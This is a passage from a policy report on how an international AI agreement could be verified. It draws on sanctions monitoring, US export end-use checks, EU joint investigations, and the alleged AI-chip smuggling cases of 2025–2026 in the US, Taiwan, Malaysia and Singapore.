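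The mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). North Korea was still under the same sanctions, but the committee overseeing them had lost its investigators. An AI agreement could avoid this by continuing the verifier's mandate unless a large majority votes to end it, much as a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council object. A great power could still leave the agreement or stop paying, but it could not abolish the verifier on its own.

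### The allies' replacement

In October 2024 the United States and ten other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea, according to a joint statement by the team.

The team's first report, in May 2025, was on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. It included pictures of North Korean weapons found in Ukraine (Al Yahyai, 2025). The UN panel, which had a Russian member, would have struggled to agree on such a report. Part of the case was no longer in dispute, because Russia and North Korea had acknowledged a month earlier that North Korean soldiers had fought for Russia.

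The next report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and the country's IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. In January 2026 the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months since that report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). The update came from one government, and outsiders cannot easily check who was behind each theft.

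The new team's main advantage over the panel is that a government under investigation cannot delay the team's reports or remove passages from them. The team is not obviously faster. Its first report came out 13 months after the panel closed, and it published two reports in its first year, which was the panel's normal rate.

The drawback was a narrower membership. Guyana, Ecuador and Sierra Leone regretted the Russian veto, but the team that replaced the panel has no members from Africa or Latin America. It consists of the United States and its allies, which both supply the evidence and approve the conclusions. A port authority in a non-aligned country could act on a UN report without seeming to side with the United States, which is harder to do with a report from this team. Officials who distrust the team's members have less reason to believe its findings, though the findings may be just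 as accurate.

A similar coalition could monitor AI chips from outside, using its members' satellites, customs records and chip makers. It could probably track smugglers in its members' ports quite well. But it would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and China would treat its reports as American accusations. It therefore looks less useful as a first choice than as a fallback if a great power cripples the common verifier.

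### End-use checks and who hears about them

Exporting states can also carry out end-use checks, in which their officials visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, runs the best-documented programme.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes how a check works. An analyst in the United States picks a shipment and asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice and bill of lading. The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company, or both. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, arranges the visit, looks for the goods and sends back any evidence. The analyst recommends a rating, and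 a supervisor decides. The rating is favourable if the buyer is complying, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company had no office at its address.

The exporter, the embassy, the host government and the buyer may all know about an end-use check before it happens, and the exporter's sales staff may have good reasons to warn a valued customer. End-use checks therefore work poorly as surprise inspections, but they can still catch a buyer who has resold the goods and cannot get them back.

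China's commerce ministry arranges US export checks in the country, and its officials accompany the American officer. A report by the chairman of a US House committee, as summarised by Baker McKenzie, found that the two countries' agreement allows only one full-time American export control officer in China and requires Chinese consent for each check. A former US Commerce Department official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry sometimes gave officers only half a day to complete a check. That is enough time to count the servers in one hall, but not to trace any that are missing.

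### Two periods of 60 days

Chinese officials also refused or postponed visits, citing Covid-19 rules or scheduling conflicts, the South China Morning Post reported. On 7 October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to deter such delays. If the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and restrictions. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS moves the company to the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence they will usually not get. Thompson Hine (2022) confirms both 60-day periods.

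Wilson Sonsini noted that the policy applies whether the company or its government is to blame, so the company can suffer even if it was willing to be inspected. This is hard on an innocent buyer, but BIS cannot punish a Chinese ministry directly, and a company losing its suppliers has a strong reason to lobby it.

BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. By December, BIS head Alan Estevez saw a "change in attitude" in the ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS soon took 27 organisations off the list after verifying that they were genuine (*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*).

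Later figures also suggest that the policy helped. BIS approved 62 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in the fiscal year that ended just before the announcement, 238 in the next year and 174 in the year after that. But the policy may explain only part of the increase, because China also lifted most of its Covid-19 restrictions in the winter after the announcement, and the figures include Hong Kong.

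The threat works because the company wants to keep buying American goods. An AI verifier would sell nothing, but its members could agree to stop chip sales to any site whose government blocked an inspection. That would put pressure on a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no lawful supplier to lose, or on a country that already cannot buy the best chips. It would also be slow. A host government could stall for 120 days before the heavier penalty applied, and an owner needs far less time than that to clear a server hall.

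### What the numbers show

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had about 12 such officers in June 2025, when it asked Congress for money to raise the number to 30 (Axios, 2025). They therefore averaged roughly 135 checks each in the year, or between two and three a week. The Commerce Department has since asked for 40 more officers in its 2027 budget, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

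*Export Controls* (US Government Accountability Office (GAO), 2025) describes how BIS covers regions where it has no officer. BIS sends agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, or asks American diplomats to do a check as a "favor". Some of those diplomats work for an agency that promotes American exports, so they may have to check a distributor they previously introduced to an American seller. The report is about firearms, but chip checks would have the same conflict. GAO also notes that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm only that the forwarder passed the goods on. If chips travel through several middlemen, a favourable result for one of them reveals little about where the chips ended up.

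The annual report's enforcement summary does not give the share of unfavourable results. The most recent detailed figures come from the inspector general's audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) |
| Both years | 676 | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |

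Almost 20 per cent of these checks were not favourable, which BIS cited as proof that the checks work, but most of those were checks that officers could not complete. The unfavourable share rose sixfold in a year, which could mean that more goods were going astray or that analysts had become better at choosing whom to visit. Because BIS picks shipments it already considers risky, nobody can tell from the figures which explanation is right, or use the 6 per cent to estimate how many shipments overall end up in the wrong hands. The US State Department's separate programme for weapons exports has a much higher rate, with just under a third of its 2025 cases unfavourable (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg), but it covers different goods and selects its cases differently.

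Checks reach a tiny share of shipments. In 2024 BIS made 174 checks for China and Hong Kong, compared with almost 1.8 million exports. If 1,000 of those exports had been illegal and BIS had chosen at random, it would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of checking any of them. BIS fairly objects that most exports are harmless or outside its authority, but this also means that the checks' effectiveness depends almost entirely on how well analysts choose what to check. The inspector general found that most of the analysts interviewed did not know or did not use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past year, while another went back five years.

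### What happened after the visit

The audits give firmer evidence of BIS's own failures, because auditors can compare each file with the rules. In the Russia and Belarus cases, analysts opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off an internal watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. For seven checks the analysts could find no documents, not even the officer's trip report, which would leave a prosecutor with very little to show a court.

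The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of the 642 export checks approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024 were still open. Of those, 23 had never been carried out, and another 38 were still open more than a year after the deadline for closing them. Managers learned of the delays from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. The bureau accepted the recommendations but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of that work.

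Neither secrecy nor an uncooperative host caused these failures. An AI verifier could make a sound referral that leads to no action because an official forgot to pass it on. Verifiers should therefore ask national authorities to report back by a fixed date, even if only to say that they are still investigating.

It is also unclear how often an end-use check leads to punishment. BIS investigations produced 65 criminal convictions of people and companies in the 2025 fiscal year, and the bureau fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for selling chip-design tools to blacklisted organisations in China. The annual report does not link these outcomes to end-use checks. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened during the audit period, and such cases usually take four to five years. According to Mondaq, a 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on licence applications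 and end-use checks for listed companies. These reports may make the link easier to trace.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests reserving physical inspections of AI chips for high-risk exports, because inspections are effective but expensive. Cheaper methods, such as remote location checks, could help inspectors decide where to go. Independent auditors could do some of the inspections if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet.

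### Joint investigation teams

A foreign officer conducting an end-use check remains outside the host country's criminal justice system. EU law goes much further by letting police and prosecutors from several states work on one case as a joint investigation team. Their authorities sign a written agreement that specifies the team's members, leaders, purpose and end date. The team follows the law of whichever state it is working in, and someone from that state leads it there.

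The main advantage of a joint team is that its members can share evidence directly. If a French officer in the team needs records from Amsterdam, a Dutch colleague can ask the Dutch authorities for them as in a domestic case, without a formal request from France. This would have helped the German prosecutors in Gotthard Lerch's case. Officers can also attend searches abroad and, if both states agree, carry out some investigative measures themselves.

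Two EU agencies support the teams. Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work together, advises on the agreement and can pay for travel and translation. Europol, the police agency, analyses data and compares it with other cases. Neither can search a building or arrest anyone, so they are in a similar position to an AI verifier.

In 2020 France and the Netherlands formed a team to investigate EncroChat, a company whose encrypted phones were popular with criminals. French police had traced its servers to a data centre in France and used them to plant software on the phones. For more than two months the team read messages that users believed were secret. In June EncroChat discovered the intrusion and told its customers to get rid of their phones, but the police already had millions of messages. By 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide.

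The case also shows that sharing evidence can spread a dispute over methods to other countries. France treated the workings of its software as a defence secret, so defendants elsewhere could not examine how the police had obtained the evidence against them, and many challenged it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, but a less trusting court could have excluded it, and prosecutors there would have had no power to make France explain its methods.

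In April 2022 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor joined a team that Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine had formed to investigate crimes in the war in Ukraine. An AI verifier could plausibly join a chip-smuggling investigation on similar terms, supplying serial numbers and technical advice while national officers did the searching. It would have to assume that anything it shared might be disclosed under the rules of the most open country in the team. The method also depends on every state wanting the case to succeed, so no government would sign such an agreement to investigate its own defence ministry.

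### Forbidding companies to warn their customers

Police and verifiers also have to ask private companies for information, and any of those companies could warn the suspect. Banking law makes this kind of warning an offence, known as tipping off. A bank that suspects money laundering must report its client to a national financial intelligence unit and may not tell the client about the report. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, expects every country to have such a ban and to protect staff who report in good faith. In Britain, an employee who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years.

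The silence can be hard on the client. In 2005 the British bank NatWest blocked the account of a company called Squirrell and would not explain why. A judge had some sympathy for the company but ruled that the bank had done what the law required. Clients can also tell from a blocked account that something is wrong, even though the bank's staff are forbidden to explain it. It is hard to know how well the offence of warning clients works, because a client who is warned moves the money, and the bank's records may never show why.

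Data-centre operators and chip distributors could have a similar duty. An operator knows how much power a tenant uses, and a distributor knows where it sent each chip. Under a tipping-off law, if the verifier asked a distributor for the serial numbers of chips delivered to the warehouse near the port, a sales manager who told the buyer about the request would be committing a crime. The law would have to override contracts that oblige operators to tell tenants about official enquiries, and it would have to let staff talk to the company's lawyers.

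American courts can forbid cloud companies from telling customers that police have asked for their data. Microsoft sued the government in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 of these secrecy orders in 18 months and that more than two thirds had no end date. It dropped the case the next year, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year. An AI law should probably require an end date for secrecy orders from the start, so that innocent customers eventually learn about the enquiry and can complain.

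A duty to report suspicions would be harder to design well than a duty to keep quiet about official enquiries. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, partly because they risk a penalty for reporting too little and almost none for reporting too much. There are far fewer data centres than bank accounts, but a nervous operator could still report every tenant whose power use changed. Clear triggers for reporting would help, such as a customer who refuses to let staff see the racks or a buyer whose delivery address keeps changing.

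Such a law would work best on established companies with a licence and a reputation to protect. A broker who sells smuggled chips is already breaking the law and would gain little by obeying this one. A data centre may also depend on one large tenant for most of its income, which makes it more loyal to that customer than a bank with a million clients is to any one of them. If the host government is protecting the site, it can order the operator to report the verifier's questions to a ministry.

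## What the chip-smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 show

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers have since moved large numbers of them through other parts of Asia. The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 enforce national law, chiefly American export controls, and no international verifier took part in any of them. They show how police, customs officers and chip companies behave when a private group hides compute from governments that want to find it, but they reveal very little about a government that hides its own. Most of the cases are unfinished. Except where one Texas man and his company pleaded guilty, the accounts of what the smugglers did are allegations that no court is known to have tested.

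### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling chips out of the United States. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That would be about 5,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the H100 price that Scher and colleagues use. Wire transfers of more than $50 million from China helped pay for them. Officials seized over $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

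Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, with conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in American warehouses with labels naming a company that did not exist. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

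Press accounts of the case describe an undercover agent and a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers dissolved their group chat about five minutes after drivers reported that police were at the warehouse. The drivers could see the police, so the smugglers didn't need a leak to find out. Investigators must still have obtained the messages somehow, because people outside the group know how quickly it reacted. Prosecutors left both the agent and the chat out of their press announcement, so a smuggler who read only the announcement would not have learned about either.

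The smugglers' alarm may even have helped the prosecution. After officials detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what false story his company could tell to get it back, and that discussion is part of the charges against him. A tip-off does less harm if the police can still find out what the suspects say next, which a verifier could not do by itself.

The Commerce Department, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI ran the investigation. The Justice Department named no foreign agency and did not disclose where the first lead came from. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026, and Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings. Hsu's sentence and the outcome of the other two cases are unconfirmed.

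### Replicas in the warehouse

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the company was not a defendant and that it said it had cooperated with investigators.

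According to a summary of the indictment by CFO Dive, workers assembled most of the servers in the United States and shipped them to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to the buyer, a company in Southeast Asia. A shipping firm there allegedly put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors said about $510 million worth were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest. Some press reports describe the buyer as a Thai company, but prosecutors did not name it (Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026)).

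Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to fill warehouses with non-working replicas so that Super Micro's own compliance staff would believe the buyer still had the real servers. The defendants allegedly prepared in a similar way for an end-use check by the Commerce Department in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could move them between real boxes and fake ones, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

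If that is true, serial numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, at least when printed on stickers. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels would have approved the warehouse. Switching servers on is a fairly simple way to detect replicas, because replicas do not work. If half the servers in a hall were fakes, testing five at random would expose at least one about 97 per cent of the time. But an official with half a day and no right to touch the equipment may not be able to insist on this test.

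Liaw left Super Micro's board after the indictment. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the charges had yet to be answered, and in August the press still treated the accusations as unproven.

### Taiwan starts with a customs form

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have given a much fuller account of a smaller scheme. They allege that Flying Tiger Technology, which was on Nvidia's list of approved buyers, bought 130 servers by claiming that it would install them in Taiwan. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong.

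The servers used Nvidia's B300, which is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100. A standard server holds eight B300s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so one server would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16. The 74 servers together are equivalent to about 1,400 H100s.

Nvidia and Super Micro required a site visit for orders of eight servers or more. UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* describes how the group allegedly evaded this check. A Super Micro sales manager named Lin explained the review procedure to Flying Tiger in advance so that it could prepare its papers. A project manager at a data-centre company made it look as if Flying Tiger was renting a working server room. On 10 September 2025, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro, some unaware of the plan, visited the room and accepted a price quotation as proof of a lease.

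王 (2026) reports in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* that the room did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. At around 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have drawn about 1.8 megawatts, so comparing that figure with the electricity supply would have revealed the shortfall. An Nvidia manager named Chang (not the man charged in New York) allegedly knew the room was inadequate and emailed his superiors that the check was complete.

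Another Super Micro manager discovered the scheme, allegedly by looking up stock in the company's internal system. Prosecutors say that instead of reporting it, he hinted to Lin that he knew and received a share of the business. Verification plans that rely on whistleblowers have to allow for this, because a smuggler can offer an employee money sooner than a verifier can offer protection.

Reports differ on how the authorities discovered the smuggling. According to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, customs officers became suspicious when the exporter tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan, and told him to get a permit for strategic high-tech goods. He supported his application with a forged page from Super Micro's website, which exposed the scheme. UDN's *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告* credits the Coast Guard with tracing shipments that had false papers. These accounts could both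 be true, and in both the lead came from local officials. 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, calls the inquiry independent, though it followed the American indictment, which may have made customs officers more alert. The reports name no American agency among the investigators.

Investigators carried out the first searches on 20 May 2026, at 12 sites according to press accounts. *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reports that they did not search Super Micro's regional headquarters until 29 June. They detained the Nvidia manager only in July. So anyone further up the chain had at least 40 days' warning. The prosecutors may have had little choice, since they worked their way up from the trader they arrested first. Flying Tiger's head is still wanted, but it is not publicly known when he fled or whether the first raids prompted him to.

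On 24 August prosecutors charged eight people over the servers. Some reports count nine, apparently because they include a man accused only of helping to strip assets from a reseller involved in the deal. The charges have not yet been tested at trial. In November the prosecutors denied that officials had intervened, after Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwan's government for help (World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*).

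### Malaysia and Singapore

On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipping documents described them as electronic components. According to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, the servers were in transit between two Asian countries without the permit that Malaysia requires. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind at least five cases, including one in which 72 servers were seized in June.

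Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the October shipment was worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 a server. The servers seized in June were worth less than half as much each, so the later shipment probably held newer or better chips. Customs attributed both finds to inspections and did not say whether they had acted on a tip. A Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment was helping the investigators, but no arrests had been reported by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

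Authorities seized a total of 158 servers in Taiwan and in the two Malaysian cases. At $400,000 each, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought about 6,000 servers. The comparison is rough because the models and prices differ. But if prosecutors are right about that case, customs officers in transit countries have stopped only a small part of the trade.

Singapore acted earlier, charging two of its citizens in early 2025 with conspiracy to commit fraud for allegedly promising suppliers in 2024 that servers would go only to authorised users. Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025) reports that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips and went on to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said his government did not know where they were. An anonymous tip reportedly started the investigation. The outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

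After the servers crossed just one border, neither government could account for them. Singapore could still prosecute, because the alleged lie took place in Singapore and prosecutors did not need to find the hardware. A verifier would need to find it, because its main task is to establish who is using the chips.

### When breaking American rules is not a crime

| Case | First lead | Law used | Foreign agencies named |
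|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Not disclosed | US export and smuggling law | None |
| Super Micro | Not disclosed | US export law | None |
| Taiwan | Customs and the Coast Guard | Breach of trust and forgery | None |
| Malaysia | Customs inspections | Strategic Trade Act | None |
| Singapore | Reportedly an anonymous tip | Fraud | Unclear |

Foreign agencies may still have helped, since governments often keep such help secret. But the list of laws shows how countries have dealt with dual criminality. Breaking American export rules is reportedly not a crime in Taiwan, but making false statements can be, as it can nearly everywhere else. States that apply dual criminality usually require the conduct to be a crime in both places, but the two offences need not have the same name. A false statement about who will use a server could therefore support a request for help even where the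 export itself is legal.

But fraud and breach of trust need a victim. The Keelung prosecutors argue that the defendants harmed Nvidia and Super Micro by undermining their sales controls, damaging their reputations and share prices, and causing late deliveries for which the companies had to compensate customers. This is an odd way to describe the harm, because these commercial losses are presumably not why Taiwan sent three agencies to search offices. It also makes the case depend on the companies. Nvidia has said that it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew about the diversion, so one of the supposed victims disputes a central part of the charge. If a seller knew where its servers were going, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had deceived it.

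The penalties also reflect the substitute offence. The Keelung prosecutors want prison terms of between 18 months and five years, the legal maximum. In the United States, Yuan could get 20 years. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, Flying Tiger's managers made about $21.2 million after paying for the goods. That is nearly $290,000 for each server that reached China. With that much to gain, a modest risk of five years in prison may not deter many people.

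Malaysia avoided the problem by creating its own offence. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country (The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*). Customs officers can therefore seize a shipment for lacking a permit, without proving that anyone deceived Nvidia or that the chips were going to China.

An AI agreement should follow Malaysia's example. Taiwan's charges would not cover someone who buys chips honestly but never declares them, or a company that openly rents them for a forbidden training run, because neither has defrauded anyone. Unless members made both acts crimes before the first referral, their prosecutors would have to look for a lie in paperwork that might not contain one.

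### The trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Its sources said officials did this only with selected shipments under investigation. In one 2024 case, the boxes had large trackers on the outside, and smaller ones were hidden in the packaging and the servers.

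This was a clear case of method exposure. Any reseller who read the report learned that taking a tracker off a box was not enough, because there might be another inside the machine. The sources were anonymous, and their motives are unknown.

The report may have done less damage than it seems, because experienced smugglers already knew to look for trackers. Resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely checked diverted shipments for them. American prosecutors had also just charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Malaysia and Singapore, and an affidavit in the case described someone telling an accomplice to look carefully for a tracker. In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the article's adaptation cost was limited to people who learned from it to start looking. Those were probably newcomers, who are also easier to catch by other means.

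A smuggler who finds a hidden tracker learns that investigators use this method and that they are interested in that particular shipment. He can then abandon the warehouse or send the tracker somewhere misleading, so investigators who hide one should be ready to act quickly if it stops moving or its signal disappears.

### What later smugglers have learned

A careful smuggler could learn a good deal about avoiding detection from the published cases. He could learn from the Super Micro indictment to keep his stickers out of view of surveillance cameras. Operation Gatekeeper suggests that investigators notice large wire transfers from China. He could also learn from the Taiwanese indictment to rent a room with enough electricity and not to fabricate a web page to support a permit application.

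There is little evidence so far that anyone has used these lessons. In Malaysia, customs announced the June seizure at a press conference and explained that the paperwork had described the servers as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Less than four months later, what officials believe was the same syndicate used the same free trade zone at the same airport and described its servers as electronic components. The syndicate may not have known about the announcement, may have expected most shipments to get through anyway, or may have moved most of its trade elsewhere, so that customs caught only what remained.

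Flying Tiger's group also carried on after a public warning, the American indictment of Super Micro's co-founder, which became news on 19 March 2026. The group's eight servers left Japan for Hong Kong on 11 April, and it then tried to export 56 more. The earlier shipments had gone directly to China or through Indonesia, so the group had changed its route. But prosecutors say it arranged to control the Japanese company in February 2025, more than a year before the indictment, so the change is weak evidence that the group was adapting to the warning.

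The smugglers' search for trackers is the best-documented adaptation, and it began before the press report. The other disclosure that clearly helped smugglers came from Lin, the Super Micro manager who allegedly told Flying Tiger what the reviewers would ask. His help was more useful than anything in a court filing because he could explain the procedure the group had to pass. A verifier should therefore worry at least as much about leaks from its own staff and the staff of chip companies as about what prosecutors reveal at trial.

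This evidence is biased because it comes from people who were caught, so it leaves out smugglers who read the indictments and successfully changed their methods. The Malaysian and Taiwanese cases show that some smugglers do not adapt, but they can't show how many do.

Some Chinese companies have adapted to the rules by renting chips in other countries. Customs officers can do nothing about this, because renting needs no false label or replica. The US Commerce Department released its new rule against such renting on 15 November 2026 (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

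### Ten signatures in San Francisco

On the day the department released that rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the ten countries promised to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technology.

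The actual commitment is weaker. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), never uses the word "smuggling", though its definition of sensitive technologies lists "illicit transfer" as a danger. It calls the protection of these technologies "a shared endeavor". Enforcement comes up only in the preamble, where the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". Each country therefore keeps its own rules, and none has to stop a suspicious shipment, pass on a lead, open an investigation or make anything a crime.

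The declaration's signatories resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with safe harbours and "supply chain security hubs". That group could agree on a standard permit or on contacts between customs services, which would help more than the declaration itself.

The more serious weakness is that Malaysia, Taiwan, Indonesia and Thailand did not sign. Singapore and Japan, which have both been on smuggling routes, did. In the Keelung case, 66 of the 74 servers that reached China went directly from Taiwan or through Indonesia, so on the reported routes they never entered a signatory's territory after leaving Taiwan. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Whether they did is unconfirmed, but their signatures would not close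 this gap.

### Whose law is it?

China objected to the declaration at once. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said AI should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and exclusive groupings. Applied to chip smuggling, the objection would be that the United States decides who may have advanced chips and then gets other countries' police to enforce its decision.

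One reply is that local police apply local law. Malaysian customs officers used a Malaysian statute, prosecutors in Keelung charged offences that apply to cheating any kind of company, and local courts can acquit. These governments also don't uphold every accusation. In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company there was using servers with Nvidia chips, and found no evidence of illegal trade.

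That answers the question of legal authority, and also of consent, since Malaysia's government chose to adopt the permit rule. It is less convincing on impartiality, because Malaysia adopted the rule under American pressure and the rule applies to chips of American origin. If a Chinese company made an equally fast chip, a trader could apparently move it through Kuala Lumpur without this permit. Taiwan's prosecutors complained that the defendants had damaged the island's international image, and Washington's opinion presumably mattered most.

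An AI agreement could do better by covering every chip above a certain speed, whoever made it, and by applying the same limits to American and Chinese owners. Malaysian police would then be enforcing a rule that China had also accepted, so Beijing would find it harder to call a seizure American coercion. Such a rule could also let investigators follow the hardware into China. Investigators in these cases are not reported to have recovered any chips from inside the country. American, Taiwanese and Malaysian officers can stop a lorry or an aircraft on the way there, but once a server has arrived, only the Chinese authorities can look for it.

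## Which detection methods still work once the target knows them

A smuggler who has learned from the Flying Tiger case can rent a server room with enough electricity for 130 servers, but must pay for about 1.8 megawatts of unused supply. By contrast, removing a hidden tracker costs almost nothing.

A verifier has good reasons to prefer methods that are hard to evade even for someone who understands them. The verifier can share these methods with police in any country, and a prosecutor can explain them in open court, where the defence can look for mistakes. A method that works only while it is secret becomes less useful each time it is used, so the verifier has to ration it.

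Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key should be secret, because users can quickly replace it if it leaks. For inspectors, the key is something like the building they will visit next or the 30 serial numbers they will ask to see. If that leaks, they lose one inspection and can choose again.

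The comparison is imperfect because the ability to hide chips usually depends on how much the owner will spend. A method that works against a broker with 30 chips may not work against a government willing to build a second power station.

### What each method has to keep secret

| Method | What the target can safely know | What must stay secret | Effect on a target who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
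| Power use and satellite images | That large loads need cables and cooling | How sharp military images are | Strong for very large sites, weak for a few servers |
| Supply-chain records | Which records investigators compare | Which order they suspect | Strong if separate parties hold the records |
| Location checks | The whole procedure | Each chip's key | Strong for chips that are switched on and connected |
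| On-site measurement | The instruments and rules | The date of a surprise visit and the choice of cabinets | Strong once inspectors are inside |
| Informants | How to contact the verifier | Who did so | Depends on the loyalty of the staff |
| Undercover work | That police run stings | The officer's identity and cover story | Weaker after each trial that describes one |

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the owner of a 100-megawatt site has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat from the building, even if they know they are being watched. Baker and colleagues still class satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification. That seems fair, because an image can show cooling equipment but not what it is cooling.

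Avellar rates the effectiveness of export document checks as low because people can forge documents. Forgery is harder if investigators compare records held separately by the chip maker, the airline and the electricity company, because the forger has to make all the records match. Telling smugglers about this comparison does little harm unless they have an accomplice inside one of the companies.

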